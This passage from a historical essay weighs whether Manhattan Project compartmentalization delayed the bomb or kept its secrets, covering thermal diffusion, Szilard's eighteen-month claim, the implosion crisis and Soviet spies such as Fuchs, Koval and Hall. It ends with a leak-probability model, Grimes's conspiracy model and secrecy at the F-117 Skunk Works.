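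Knowing the physics did not guarantee safety either. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reviews four accidents, two of them fatal, during experiments at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. The people involved knew as much about criticality as anyone alive. In the last accident, on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin, who had advised the Oak Ridge team on its experiments, was demonstrating by hand how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality inside a beryllium shell. He had agreed to do so on the spur of the moment. The top half of the shell dropped, the room flashed blue, and Slotin received a fatal dose of radiation. Malenfant blames poor planning, a cluttered room and a lack of formal procedures.

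Oak Ridge had no accident of this kind during the war. The episode required some redesign and took several people's time, and workers faced a serious risk until someone noticed it, but there is no sign that the episode delayed the bomb.

### The Navy's columns

The Navy's method of enriching uranium offers a better case for real delay, since it bears directly on the supply of uranium-235.

Liquid thermal diffusion was the simplest of the enrichment methods. Philip Abelson, the physicist who developed it, called the equipment "ridiculously simple" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*. Each column consisted of three 48-foot pipes, one inside another. Steam heated the inner nickel pipe, water cooled the copper pipe around it, and liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the gap of about a quarter of a millimeter between them. The lighter uranium-235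 tended to gather near the hot wall and rise, so an operator could draw slightly enriched liquid off the top.

Abelson worked for the Navy, which wanted enriched uranium for submarine reactors. Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy be left out of its deliberations. The dates below come from Abelson and from the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*.

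| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1940 | The Uranium Committee evaluates the method while Abelson is experimenting at the National Bureau of Standards |
| June 1941 | Abelson moves to the Naval Research Laboratory |
| Summer 1942 | Bush and James Conant, his colleague in directing wartime science, receive reports on the work and conclude that the method would take too long to make a major contribution |
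| January 1943 | Bush visits Abelson, then encourages the Navy to increase its support |
| Early 1943 | A review recommends expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion |
| January 1944 | The Navy starts building a 100-column plant in Philadelphia |
| Late April 1944 | Oppenheimer writes to Groves that Abelson's work deserves a closer look |
| September 27, 1944 | Groves's contractor starts a ninety-day countdown to get 2,142 columns running at Oak Ridge |

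By the spring of 1944 both of the Army's main enrichment plants were in serious trouble. Oppenheimer proposed using the Navy's columns to enrich the uranium slightly, then feeding the product into the electromagnetic plant to finish the enrichment. Groves saw the point at once, but he had not kept up with the Navy's progress.

Oppenheimer had learned of Abelson's work only because Abelson went around the rules. Abelson said that he had little communication with the gaseous diffusion group at Columbia University "because of secrecy". Through what he described as a fairly good intelligence system of his own, he learned in general terms which methods were in trouble. He did not know the name of Los Alamos, but he knew there was a center out west, and he made sure that someone traveling there took a copy of his report. Teller read it and told Oppenheimer, who told Groves.

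This looks very much like a loss caused by compartmentalization. Abelson knew that his columns could partly enrich uranium quickly and cheaply, and the Army knew it had a plant that would run better on partly enriched uranium. Together, those facts more or less amount to Oppenheimer's proposal.

The trouble is that several people had been in a position to put them together. Bush and Conant received reports on the Navy's work in 1942, and thermal diffusion was the first enrichment process that Groves looked into. Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025) reprints passages from his memoir in which he admits that nobody had thought of the combination "at least a year earlier" and says that he can't explain why. His best guess is that everyone was looking for a single process that would turn natural uranium into bomb material. By that standard thermal diffusion was hopeless, since he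 reckoned that doing the whole job with it would have cost at least two billion dollars, mostly because of the steam. (His memoir dates Oppenheimer's suggestion to June 1944. The Department of Energy's account, which goes by the letter, is probably more reliable.)

Groves had an obvious interest in blaming a failure of imagination instead of his own rules, but the dates largely support him. The reviewers in 1943 had access to Abelson and asked him the wrong question. Compartmentalization probably did its damage after that, when Abelson worked for over a year with almost no contact with the people whose problem he could solve. An engineer from the electromagnetic plant might well have seen the solution on an occasional visit.

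On rough figures, the year's delay in having the idea could have delayed the bomb by about two months at most. The electromagnetic plant's output rose roughly in proportion to the share of uranium-235 in its feed. Abelson's Navy columns, run for speed, raised that share from 0.7 to 0.84 percent, an increase of a fifth. If the plant needed twelve months to collect enough for a bomb from natural uranium, it would have needed ten with the enriched feed, and only if the columns had supplied it from its first day.

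The real loss must have been smaller. The Oak Ridge columns did run in 1945, so the project still got part of the benefit. And Groves could build them so quickly in 1944 only because the power plant for gaseous diffusion was nearly finished and could supply the steam. A year earlier, he would have had to find steam elsewhere, competing with other wartime users of boilers. The loss was probably several weeks.

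### Szilard's eighteen months

The most famous estimate is much larger. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American effort and spent the war at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told a Senate committee in 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months.

In the version that the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, Szilard blamed compartmentalization for the "failure to realize" that the project might produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. He added, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," and explained that nobody had put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment". People usually take "it" to mean the bomb, but it could also mean the realization.

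Szilard was complaining about a mistake from the project's early years. By the end of 1941 the project's leaders took uranium-235 seriously and had several groups working on ways to separate it. The Army did not arrive until the summer of 1942, and Groves did not arrive until that September. If compartments caused the mistake, they were the civilian committees' compartments.

The complaint has some merit. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. The American program committed itself to a bomb about a year and a half later, an interval close to Szilard's figure. This was partly because Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, didn't pass on the British reports he received. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain in August 1941 to find out why nobody had reacted, and recalled learning that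 Briggs had put the reports in his safe.

Briggs's failure to show the reports to his own committee may have been due to poor leadership rather than compartmentalization. Abelson, his informal technical adviser in 1940 and early 1941, described him in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview as a fine old gentleman who did not know nuclear physics and was too old to lead a vigorous program. An energetic chairman under the same security rules would surely have shared the reports with the committee's members, who had every right to see them.

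Szilard's figure is also hard to reconcile with the project's timeline. The first bomb was tested in July 1945, so eighteen months earlier would have been January 1944. Paxton dates the start of construction on the gaseous diffusion plant to August 1943 and its operation to the summer of 1945. To move both dates forward by eighteen months, the builders would have had to start in February 1942, when Abelson was still five months from his first encouraging results and the first reactor was ten months away. In 1940, enriching uranium had looked to Abelson like "a terrible, terrible job", and only a few grams of uranium hexafluoride had ever been made before he started. An earlier decision would have helped, but the engineers would still have had to invent the processes, and they could not have moved every step forward by the same amount.

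Much of the later delay had causes other than compartmentalization. The first large magnets for the electromagnetic plant failed soon after operators switched them on, and engineers who took one apart found rust and dirt bridging the gaps in its coils. They blamed the manufacturer for not keeping its work clean enough. Szilard knew well about such problems. Manley remembered him as brilliant, impatient and very irritable about procurement, and said he could get quite worked up about slow uranium metal production or the trouble with graphite.

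Szilard also argued on another occasion that compartmentalization was not "too successful", because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". He may have been right, and Abelson's private intelligence system is a good example. But the more information leaked through, the less delay compartmentalization can have caused, so this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that it delayed the project by a year and a half.

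### The plutonium crisis of 1944

How did a laboratory without these internal walls cope with a nasty surprise? Los Alamos got one in 1944.

The bomb's designers had planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. The gun would fire one piece of the material into another, and the two together would exceed the critical mass. If a stray neutron started the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, the bomb would blow itself apart with very little force. Plutonium was expected to give off more stray neutrons than uranium, so the plutonium gun had to be very fast. The official history's chapter *Technical Review to August 1944* gives a target of 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit for guns of standard design. Chemists also had to reduce certain light elements in the plutonium to a few parts per million, because these impurities produced neutrons too.

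Then Segrè's group measured plutonium that had come from a reactor and found far more neutrons than anyone had planned for. The source was plutonium-240, a heavier isotope that forms in reactors and splits spontaneously. Chemists could not remove it, and no practical gun could bring the plutonium together before the neutrons started the chain reaction. In August 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun.

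The alternative was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it goes critical. It was much faster than a gun but much harder to achieve, because the shock had to arrive evenly from all sides. Early photographs of imploding cylinders had shown jets of material racing ahead of the rest, and some people at first hoped these were optical illusions. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem within weeks, creating one new division for explosives and another for the physics of the implosion bomb. The design worked when it was tested in the New Mexico desert eleven months later.

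Openness helped when the project abandoned the gun. The chemists knew that the gun was the main reason for their extreme purity standards, so they could relax the standards and simplify their methods. The ordnance engineers knew why their gun was useless and what had to replace it. Under Groves's general rule, each group would have received new instructions with no explanation. Scientists who had attended the weekly colloquium already knew something about the problem they were moving to.

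The laboratory also had a head start on implosion. On October 28, 1943, its Governing Board had decided to push the method after calculations showed that a large enough charge would compress the metal as well as assemble it. By April 1944 the implosion group's facilities had expanded greatly. Without that decision, which the board made for other reasons, the laboratory would have been in a much worse position in August 1944.

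Free discussion did not make Los Alamos quick to change course. According to the official history, the real priority of implosion rose only slowly after the October decision, because the ordnance work was geared to the gun and "could not be redirected overnight". The laboratory's scientists were also slow to see how much they stood to gain from implosion. Openness can't fully explain the recovery, since Los Alamos also had a single urgent goal, a director whom nearly everyone trusted and almost unlimited money. No compartmentalized laboratory faced the same crisis, so there is nothing to compare it with. Still, I think it would have been harder to move hundreds of people onto implosion while forbidding them to ask why.

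### What Groves got right

Groves believed that narrow tasks kept people working, and the best evidence for and against him comes from the same room at Los Alamos.

The laboratory used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how an implosion would go. Stanley Frankel, who had set the system up, became fascinated by what the machines could do. According to Feynman, Frankel sat in a room getting a tabulator to print arctangents automatically while the real work became very slow. The story supports Groves's concern that scientists would follow their curiosity instead of doing the project's work.

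The Army chose young soldiers with engineering ability to run the punched-card machines, but they spent their days punching in numbers without knowing what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group from Frankel, Oppenheimer got special permission for him to tell them. The soldiers started working nights without supervision and inventing better methods. They finished nine problems in three months, after completing only three in nine months before they were told.

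That is nine times the rate, but the lecture can't account for all of it. The group also had a new boss who didn't spend his time computing arctangents, and it had learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors. Feynman credited the improvement to telling the men what they were doing. He was there, and he may be right that this was the largest cause, but the three changes came at about the same time and nobody measured their effects separately.

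Abelson saw something similar in the manufacture of his columns. The gap between the pipes had to be very even, and his small team threw out any pipe that wasn't round enough. When outside manufacturers made the columns by the hundred, the quality fell. He thought this was partly because the system judged manufacturers by speed and number, but also because they "couldn't be told too much" and so did not understand why the spacing mattered.

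Most of Groves's workforce was not in this position, since builders and factory hands seldom needed to know about the rest of the project. The project employed 160,000 people at its peak, according to *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a profile of the historian Stanley Goldberg.

Goldberg at first shared the common view of Groves as a "bumbling redneck" obsessed with procedure. Research in the archives convinced him that Groves was "a genius at putting large organizations together", who broke an enormous job into manageable pieces and reassembled them in under three years. Goldberg also thought that earlier histories had overemphasized the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. This correction is useful because physicists wrote many of the memoirs, and they naturally remembered being kept out of seminars more vividly than equipment arriving on time.

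Groves's power to get materials probably sped up the bomb more than any change in the information rules could have. On his first day he demanded the highest priority rating for the project from the head of the war production agency, and got it by threatening to tell the president that the man disagreed with him. Abelson's plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, by contrast, had the lowest of twenty-three priority ratings, and he and his four colleagues had to talk the yard's workers into helping them.

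Goldberg argues that Groves was a good organizer, but that doesn't quite justify compartmentalization. Any large factory divides up its work, and most still let a worker ask what the next department is doing. Groves had to divide the job to finish it, but he forbade people working on different pieces to talk to each other because he wanted secrecy. When he later claimed that the rule had also made them more efficient, he was crediting it with gains that came mostly from his planning.

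James Franck, a physicist who worked at Chicago, gave a fairer verdict at a conference in September 1945. He said the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy, but "we have to admit that they had to be". He also said the policy had come at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

### How much delay?

Franck did not quantify the lost time. Evidence about the period after the Army took over suggests that the uranium bomb was delayed by several weeks, with two months as a generous upper limit. Nearly all of that delay involved thermal diffusion, and it resulted partly from compartmentalization and partly from a committee asking the wrong question. The scare at Oak Ridge and Condon's departure caused no measurable delay. The IBM group's slow progress may have delayed the plutonium bomb a little, although the implosion program had many other difficulties at the time.

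The upper estimate of two months could be too low, because most of the known cases involve somebody getting around the rules. Segrè pushed his way into the plant, and Abelson slipped his report to a traveler. If an engineer at Oak Ridge had the answer to a problem in Chicago but never heard about the problem, no historian would know.

Compartmentalization may have caused a longer delay before 1942, perhaps several months, if members of the Uranium Committee would have acted on the British reports that Briggs kept from them. Szilard's figure of eighteen months would be right only if compartments caused nearly all of the slow start and the engineers could have made up all of the difference, and there is little evidence for either.

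## Did compartmentalization keep the secrets?

Under Army control, compartmentalization probably delayed the bomb program by a few weeks. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what information the policy kept from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, the countries whose spies the project's leaders expected.

Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing about the project. In early 1944, its leaders reported that they had discovered no Axis espionage, only "suspicious indications". According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they found no evidence of Axis espionage later in the war either. When German nuclear physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, several refused at first to believe it, which suggests that German intelligence had no good source inside the project.

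That was a success for secrecy, but it is weak evidence that compartments worked. Compartments limit what an insider can give away, and while the Soviet Union had several insiders, the other two countries had none as far as anyone knows.

Hiding the project from Germany may even have made it easier for the Soviet Union to spy on. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, explains that because the project's existence was secret, security officers had to keep every employee from revealing it. This spread them too thinly to screen the few people who would learn a great deal.

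### What the Soviet Union got from the divided sites

In a 2017 interview for Manhattan Project Voices, the historian John Earl Haynes said the KGB spent several frustrating years in the United States without successfully contacting any of the people Moscow had first named. For a couple of years, its main source on the American project was Britain, which was exchanging information with the Americans.

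The Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley was among the first American sites to leak. In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member who worked there to keep the job and learn about the secret work. That employee and others passed information to the party, which gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. American counterintelligence officers knew about the leak by February 1943, and the laboratory dismissed the suspects. A later Berkeley source told consular officials about reactors, some chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. In Chicago, a Soviet agent with an engineering background got considerable technical information from several employees before the FBI found out in April 1944.

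As far as the record shows, none of these people handed over a bomb design, and few of them can have seen one. The same is true of Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Anglo-Canadian project in Montreal, who visited the Chicago laboratory three times in 1944. He gave Soviet officers a written report on atomic research and tiny samples of two uranium isotopes. According to a Soviet telegram of August 1945, he estimated that the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge was producing 400 grams of uranium-235 a day. Groves doubted that May knew more than generally how the bomb was built, because someone would have had to break the compartmentalization rules each time he learned more.

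The best evidence that the divisions between sites worked is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and convinced Communist who had been passing secrets since his early days on the British project. In 1944 he was in New York, working on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. In *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs*, Chadwick (1944) wrote that Fuchs would rather go home to England than move to Los Alamos, where he thought he would make no significant difference. Brian Cathcart, a historian of the British bomb, notes in a commentary on the letter that Fuchs did not yet know about implosion, the Hanford reactors or the possibility of a plutonium bomb. Although Fuchs was capable and trusted, and had been in New York for more than half a year, he was still unaware of half of the project.

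Compartmentalization kept him from information outside his compartment, but he still did plenty of damage because the information inside it was very valuable. The Joint Committee counted him among three British scientists with complete access to the diffusion work in New York, and by 1951 diffusion was the only enrichment method in use at Oak Ridge.

George Koval, an Iowa-born officer of Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge. According to a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of him, *Sleeper Agent*, published by the CIA (2021), the US Army drafted him, gave him technical training and sent him there in August 1944, apparently without knowing who he was. His job monitoring radiation gave him a top-secret clearance, an Army jeep and access to the whole complex. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a laboratory made the polonium for the bomb's trigger. Hagedorn credits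 him with reporting the layouts of both sites and methods for producing plutonium and polonium.

Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what was being made in their own building. But radiation was a hazard in every building there, so the man who measured it had to enter all of them.

### Did openness at Los Alamos cause the worst losses?

The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss nearly everything with each other. These leaks appear to support Groves's opposition to open discussion over Oppenheimer's defense of it.

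Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the first to give the Soviet Union important information from Los Alamos. In October 1944 he walked into the Communist Party's office in New York, and he later gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Fuchs, whom the British had sent there after all, got back in touch with his courier, Harry Gold, in February 1945. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces his 1950 statement, in which he said that he had at first concentrated on "the product of my own work" and that the worst thing he did was reveal the principle of the plutonium bomb.

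Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge that nobody understood the plutonium implosion bomb better than Fuchs, who had done much of the work on it. Hall worked on experiments for the same bomb, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. If Groves had divided Los Alamos as strictly as the rest of the project, both men would still have been in the implosion compartment.

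Stricter rules would have protected other information. Hans Bethe, who ran the Theoretical Physics Division, recalled that Fuchs did not work on the hydrogen bomb "but he could read any of the documents". Oppenheimer confirmed that the British scientists had access to all reports, including those on work they had no part in. Fuchs passed on early ideas about the hydrogen bomb, and that loss does look like a result of open access to documents.

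Groves could also have divided the work on implosion, giving the theorists only the equations and withholding details of the explosives and detonators. But to calculate how a shock wave would squeeze a ball of metal, the theorists needed to know roughly what the explosives would do and how big the ball was. These extra divisions would have taken effect around August 1944, just when the laboratory had to reorganize around implosion.

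David Greenglass's experience shows how need to know worked within the laboratory. He was an Army machinist who made molds for the explosive lenses that shaped the implosion, and his superiors told him he would learn only what his job required. At the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, his brother-in-law and sister, he testified that he first learned he was working on an atomic bomb when his wife told him in November 1944. She had heard it from Julius, who was recruiting for Soviet intelligence, so the spy ring knew the purpose of Greenglass's work before he did.

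Compartmentalization did not stop Greenglass from learning far more than his duties required. A colleague mentioned to him that a "Mr. Baker" was the physicist Niels Bohr. Greenglass gave the Rosenbergs sketches of the molds, names of scientists and possible recruits, and eventually a description of the bomb. But when a Soviet official asked him for a formula used in the lenses, he couldn't supply it. On a later trip, Gold suggested visiting him again, but Gold's superior said it wasn't worth the trouble. Greenglass's lack of scientific training probably limited the damage more than compartmentalization did.

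The fourth known spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, was an Army technician who worked on the circuits that fired the detonators. Carr and McGehee think he had only a limited view of the whole project, which suggests that even in an open laboratory, some spies could reveal more than others.

The more basic mistake with Fuchs was clearing him. The British had known since 1941 that German police reports named him as a Communist, but they could not check whether this was true. They still certified him as trustworthy, and the Manhattan District accepted their word without further inquiry. Once both governments had cleared him, his skills gave him a real need to know.

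### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation shows how compartments reduce the damage spies do. Suppose 1,000 people work on a project with ten compartments, each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any year, and anyone who leaks gives away everything they know.

If everyone knows everything, the project can expect one leak a year, and each leak exposes all ten compartments:

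1,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 10 compartments a year.

Now suppose that 980 people know one compartment each, and 20 hubs (directors, coordinators and system administrators) know all ten:

980 × 0.001 × 1 + 20 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18 compartments a year.

Expected exposure falls by 88%. The hubs are 2% of the staff but account for 17% of what remains.

The chance that at least one person leaks during the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in both cases. Compartments don't change that chance, but they limit the damage of a leak and make a total loss much less likely. In the open project any leak is a total loss, so the chance of one is also 63% a year. In the divided project only a hub can give away everything at once, and the chance that at least one of the 20 hubs will do so is about 2% a year.

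These figures count a compartment again each time someone leaks it. Over three years, roughly the time the Army ran the project before Hiroshima, an average of 9.5 of the ten compartments would leak at least once in the open version, compared with three in the divided version. After ten years, about seven would have leaked in the divided version. Compartments are therefore most useful for secrets that only have to last a few years.

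The calculation assumes that hubs are no more likely to leak than anyone else and that the project knows who its hubs are. The table shows the results without those assumptions.

| Arrangement | Compartments exposed per year | Share due to hubs | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows all ten | 10 | Everyone is a hub | 63% |
| 980 people know one each, 20 hubs know all | 1.18 | 17% | 63% |
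| The 20 hubs are ten times as likely to leak | 2.98 | 67% | 69% |
| Another 50 people can in practice see everything | 1.63 | 43% | 63% |
| 70 hubs, each ten times as likely to leak | 7.93 | 88% | 80% |

Spy recruiters look for people with broad access. About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, and the Joint Committee estimated that, partly because of compartmentalization, only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. It concluded that Soviet intelligence had largely ignored ordinary employees and concentrated on insiders. Soviet officers in Ottawa approached May knowing that he was both a Communist and an important atomic scientist. But recruiters did not always choose their sources. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered, and Koval's posting to Oak Ridge was probably luck.

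Even if hubs are ten times as likely to leak, the divided project loses less than a third as much as the open one. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of compartments, because the open project would attract recruiters too. The same number of extra leaks would raise its exposure from 10 to 11.8.

The second assumption may be worse, since the official list of hubs is usually too short. Koval was a junior soldier with a Geiger counter. Greenglass worked in a shop that took jobs from many different scientists. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked a huge collection of files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, where he had worked as a system administrator. In the formula, each of these people counts as much as a director, though organizations tend to think of them as support staff. If a project has 70 hubs instead of 20, all of them attractive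 to spies, it loses most of the benefit of being divided.

The calculation also treats ten fragments as worth ten times as much as one. A single fragment may be useless until somebody combines it with another. This helps the defender at first, because a spy with three of the ten compartments has only three of the 45 possible pairs. But each additional compartment adds more pairs than the last, and a spy with seven has 21.

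A government that steals secrets from different compartments can combine them. The 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos prohibited scientists from comparing when bomb-sized amounts of material would be needed with when they would be available. By August 1945, the Soviet government had May's estimate of production at Oak Ridge and Fuchs's account of the weapon, so an analyst in Moscow could make a comparison that most American scientists could not.

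People also carry partial knowledge from one compartment to another when they change jobs, even if a security officer closes the old compartment to them. Fuchs knew about diffusion when he left New York, and he learned about implosion at Los Alamos.

The Soviet spy network had the same weakness. The Joint Committee noted that it was strictly compartmentalized, at least for its main sources, but Gold collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs was caught, he described Gold to the FBI. Gold then led investigators to Greenglass, who led them to the Rosenbergs. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that Hall used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was worthless against him, and Hall was never charged.

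### Grimes's model of leaks

The 0.001 in the illustration is invented. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate a real figure from secrets that had come out, including the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, which Snowden exposed, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories require too many people to keep quiet.

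In its simplest form, the model takes *p* as the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year and *N* as the number of people who know it. The yearly failure rate is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes's preferred value of *p*, the chance that any one conspirator leaks the secret in a given year, is about four in a million. If the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had all known that the moon landings were fake, the yearly chance of at least one leak (φ) would be about 0.81, and the probability of exposure (*L*) would reach 95% after 3.7 years. Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* lists this result along with 3.2 years for a suppressed cure for cancer. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

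That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. With 1,000 people and Grimes's own value of *p*, the chance of exposure is about 0.4% a year, and the cumulative chance takes more than twelve years to reach 5%, a risk many governments would gladly accept.

Readers also found a mathematical error. Grimes extended the model to cases where *N* shrinks as conspirators die, but he put the current number of survivors into a formula for the chance that the secret had ever come out. That chance could then fall over time, which is impossible because a death cannot undo an earlier leak. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models for changing risks as early as 1972. Another critic objected that without the faulty equations, only a standard probability curve with unsupportable numbers remained. The error does not affect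 the moon-landing result, which uses a constant *N*, but that result still depends on the value of *p*.

A deeper problem is that Grimes could estimate *p* only from secrets that had been exposed, and nobody has a list of those still being kept. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen calls Grimes's study seriously flawed and similarly observes that it is difficult to know how many conspiracies succeed.

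For the Manhattan Project, the result of Grimes's formula depends heavily on *N*, the number of people who know the secret. If all 200,000 workers count, the formula gives about an 81% chance that the project would have become public within three years. If only 500 people knew enough to expose it, the chance is 0.6%. In this model, compartmentalization works by reducing *N*, but anyone using the model still has to decide how much a person must know to count.

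Grimes also modelled a different kind of leak, in which a conspiracy fails when the public finds out about it. Fuchs and Hall passed information about the bomb to a foreign government and told nobody else, so their leaks would not count as failures under his definition.

### Why nobody can measure the benefit

Hall and Fuchs had been informing Soviet intelligence about the atomic bomb for months when President Truman told Stalin, at the Potsdam conference on July 24, 1945, that the United States had a new and far more destructive bomb. Stalin replied only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes, who was there, concluded that Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance.

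Stealing information leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Wellerstein points out that Groves's security forces tapped phones and read mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The cases came to light later through Soviet mishaps. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, defected in Ottawa with papers that exposed May, and American codebreakers read old Soviet cables.

Officials repeatedly thought they had found all the spies. In August 1950 the Armed Forces Security Agency, which was decoding those cables, stated in a top-secret summary (AFSA 1950) that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the atomic spy ring. Hall was still free, and he remained so until his death. In 1951 the Joint Committee listed three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely betrayed them: Fuchs, May and Greenglass. The FBI uncovered Koval's past after 1954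 and learned about Seborer in 1955, when both were already in the Soviet Union. The public first heard of Koval's spying in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal, as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts, and historians confirmed Seborer's only in 2019. Counting Hall, Koval and Seborer, the committee had listed three of six spies.

There is no reason to think six is the final number, because investigators can count only the spies they find. Three discoveries could mean there were three spies and all were found, or that there were 30 and each had a one-in-ten chance of being found.

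The damage from a leak is hard to estimate, even when the leak is well known. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought Fuchs might have advanced the Soviet bomb by about a year. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, together advanced it by 18 months or more. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been that much further ahead if it had started with the same information. But the committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied during the war, and it did not know about Hall, Koval or Seborer. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can work out the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. In addition, most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to solve most of that problem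 on their own.

Leaks that compartments prevent are harder still to count, since a spy who learns nothing seldom leaves a record. Gouzenko's papers, which the Joint Committee reprinted from a Canadian inquiry, are a rare exception. They show Soviet officers in Ottawa asking a contact code-named Bacon for uranium-235. Bacon replied that it was absolutely impossible to get and that nothing was known about the Chalk River reactor site outside a small, carefully guarded group. May advised the officers not to bother with a junior colleague in Montreal who was thinking of giving them information, because the colleague "knows very little".

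Groves may have prevented another leak without knowing it. May asked in the spring of 1945 to spend a fourth period at the Chicago laboratory, this time for a month. Groves did not suspect him, but refused because he thought May had already learned too much about recent work there. Soviet officers contacted May at about the same time. If May had never been caught, the refusal would look like another case of security rules keeping a good physicist from his colleagues.

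## Do special access programs build things faster or slower?

Groves believed that compartmentalization made his scientists work faster, and people in the aerospace industry have made a similar claim about special access programs (SAPs). Their favorite example is the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service. Lockheed built it in secret at the Skunk Works, the small advanced-projects division that had developed the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes.

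### The F-117

Lockheed's Skunk Works built stealth aircraft quickly. It flew its first stealth prototype, Have Blue, 20 months after signing the contract (Westwick, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, 2021). Lockheed received the F-117 contract in November 1978. The aircraft first flew 31 months after that and was ready for operations 60 months after the contract, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992).

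The people who built Lockheed's stealth aircraft gave much of the credit to light supervision. The Air Force's monitoring team had six officers. Lockheed gave the contracting and paperwork to someone other than Alan Brown, the program manager, which left him "more time to do real work". Westwick thinks secrecy made this possible, because a highly classified program did not have many auditors and procurement officers watching it. Until the mid-1980s, Congress couldn't question the stealth budget or call program managers to testify. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has described a similar arrangement, with a protected budget, a short chain of command and a few chosen auditors.

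The F-117's development went less smoothly than its reputation suggests. When the Pentagon revealed the aircraft in 1988, officials presented it as a model program. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53 percent, and the schedule slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed.

Security caused some of the trouble. Every worker needed a Secret clearance, which took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 to a few thousand. New employees waited in a large shop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret. "It held us back," said Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works.

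Secrecy also nearly kept Lockheed out of the competition. In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked for proposals for a small stealthy fighter and did not invite Lockheed. The company had spent years reducing the radar visibility of its aircraft for the CIA, but it could not publicize the work. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, had to get a letter from the CIA before Lockheed could disclose even limited details. As with Abelson's columns and the Army's enrichment plant, the people who needed a solution were in a different compartment from the people who had the best one available.

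### Small teams and secret teams

Most of what made the Skunk Works fast had little to do with secrecy. Only one of Johnson's management rules, reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules*, is about security. It requires strict control of outsiders' access to the project and its staff. Another requires managers to restrict the number of people connected with the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual figure. That helps security, but its stated purpose is to get the work done with a few good people.

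The other rules would suit an unclassified project just as well. They give the manager almost complete control, keep reports few but require thorough records of important work, and have the contractor flight-test its own aircraft. They also require a monthly review of costs, including the projected cost of finishing. This last rule is easy to overlook because people often describe the Skunk Works as if it had escaped supervision.

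RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Air Force, studied whether ordinary programs could copy the F-117's acquisition strategy. In *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) concluded that these programs could not copy all of it and should not try. They recommended giving program offices more authority and limiting contracts to very few performance requirements. A program can do both without being classified, but both require trust between the government agencies involved and between the government and the contractor. Smith and his colleagues observed that a lack of such trust had produced many of the controls that the Air Force waived for the F-117.

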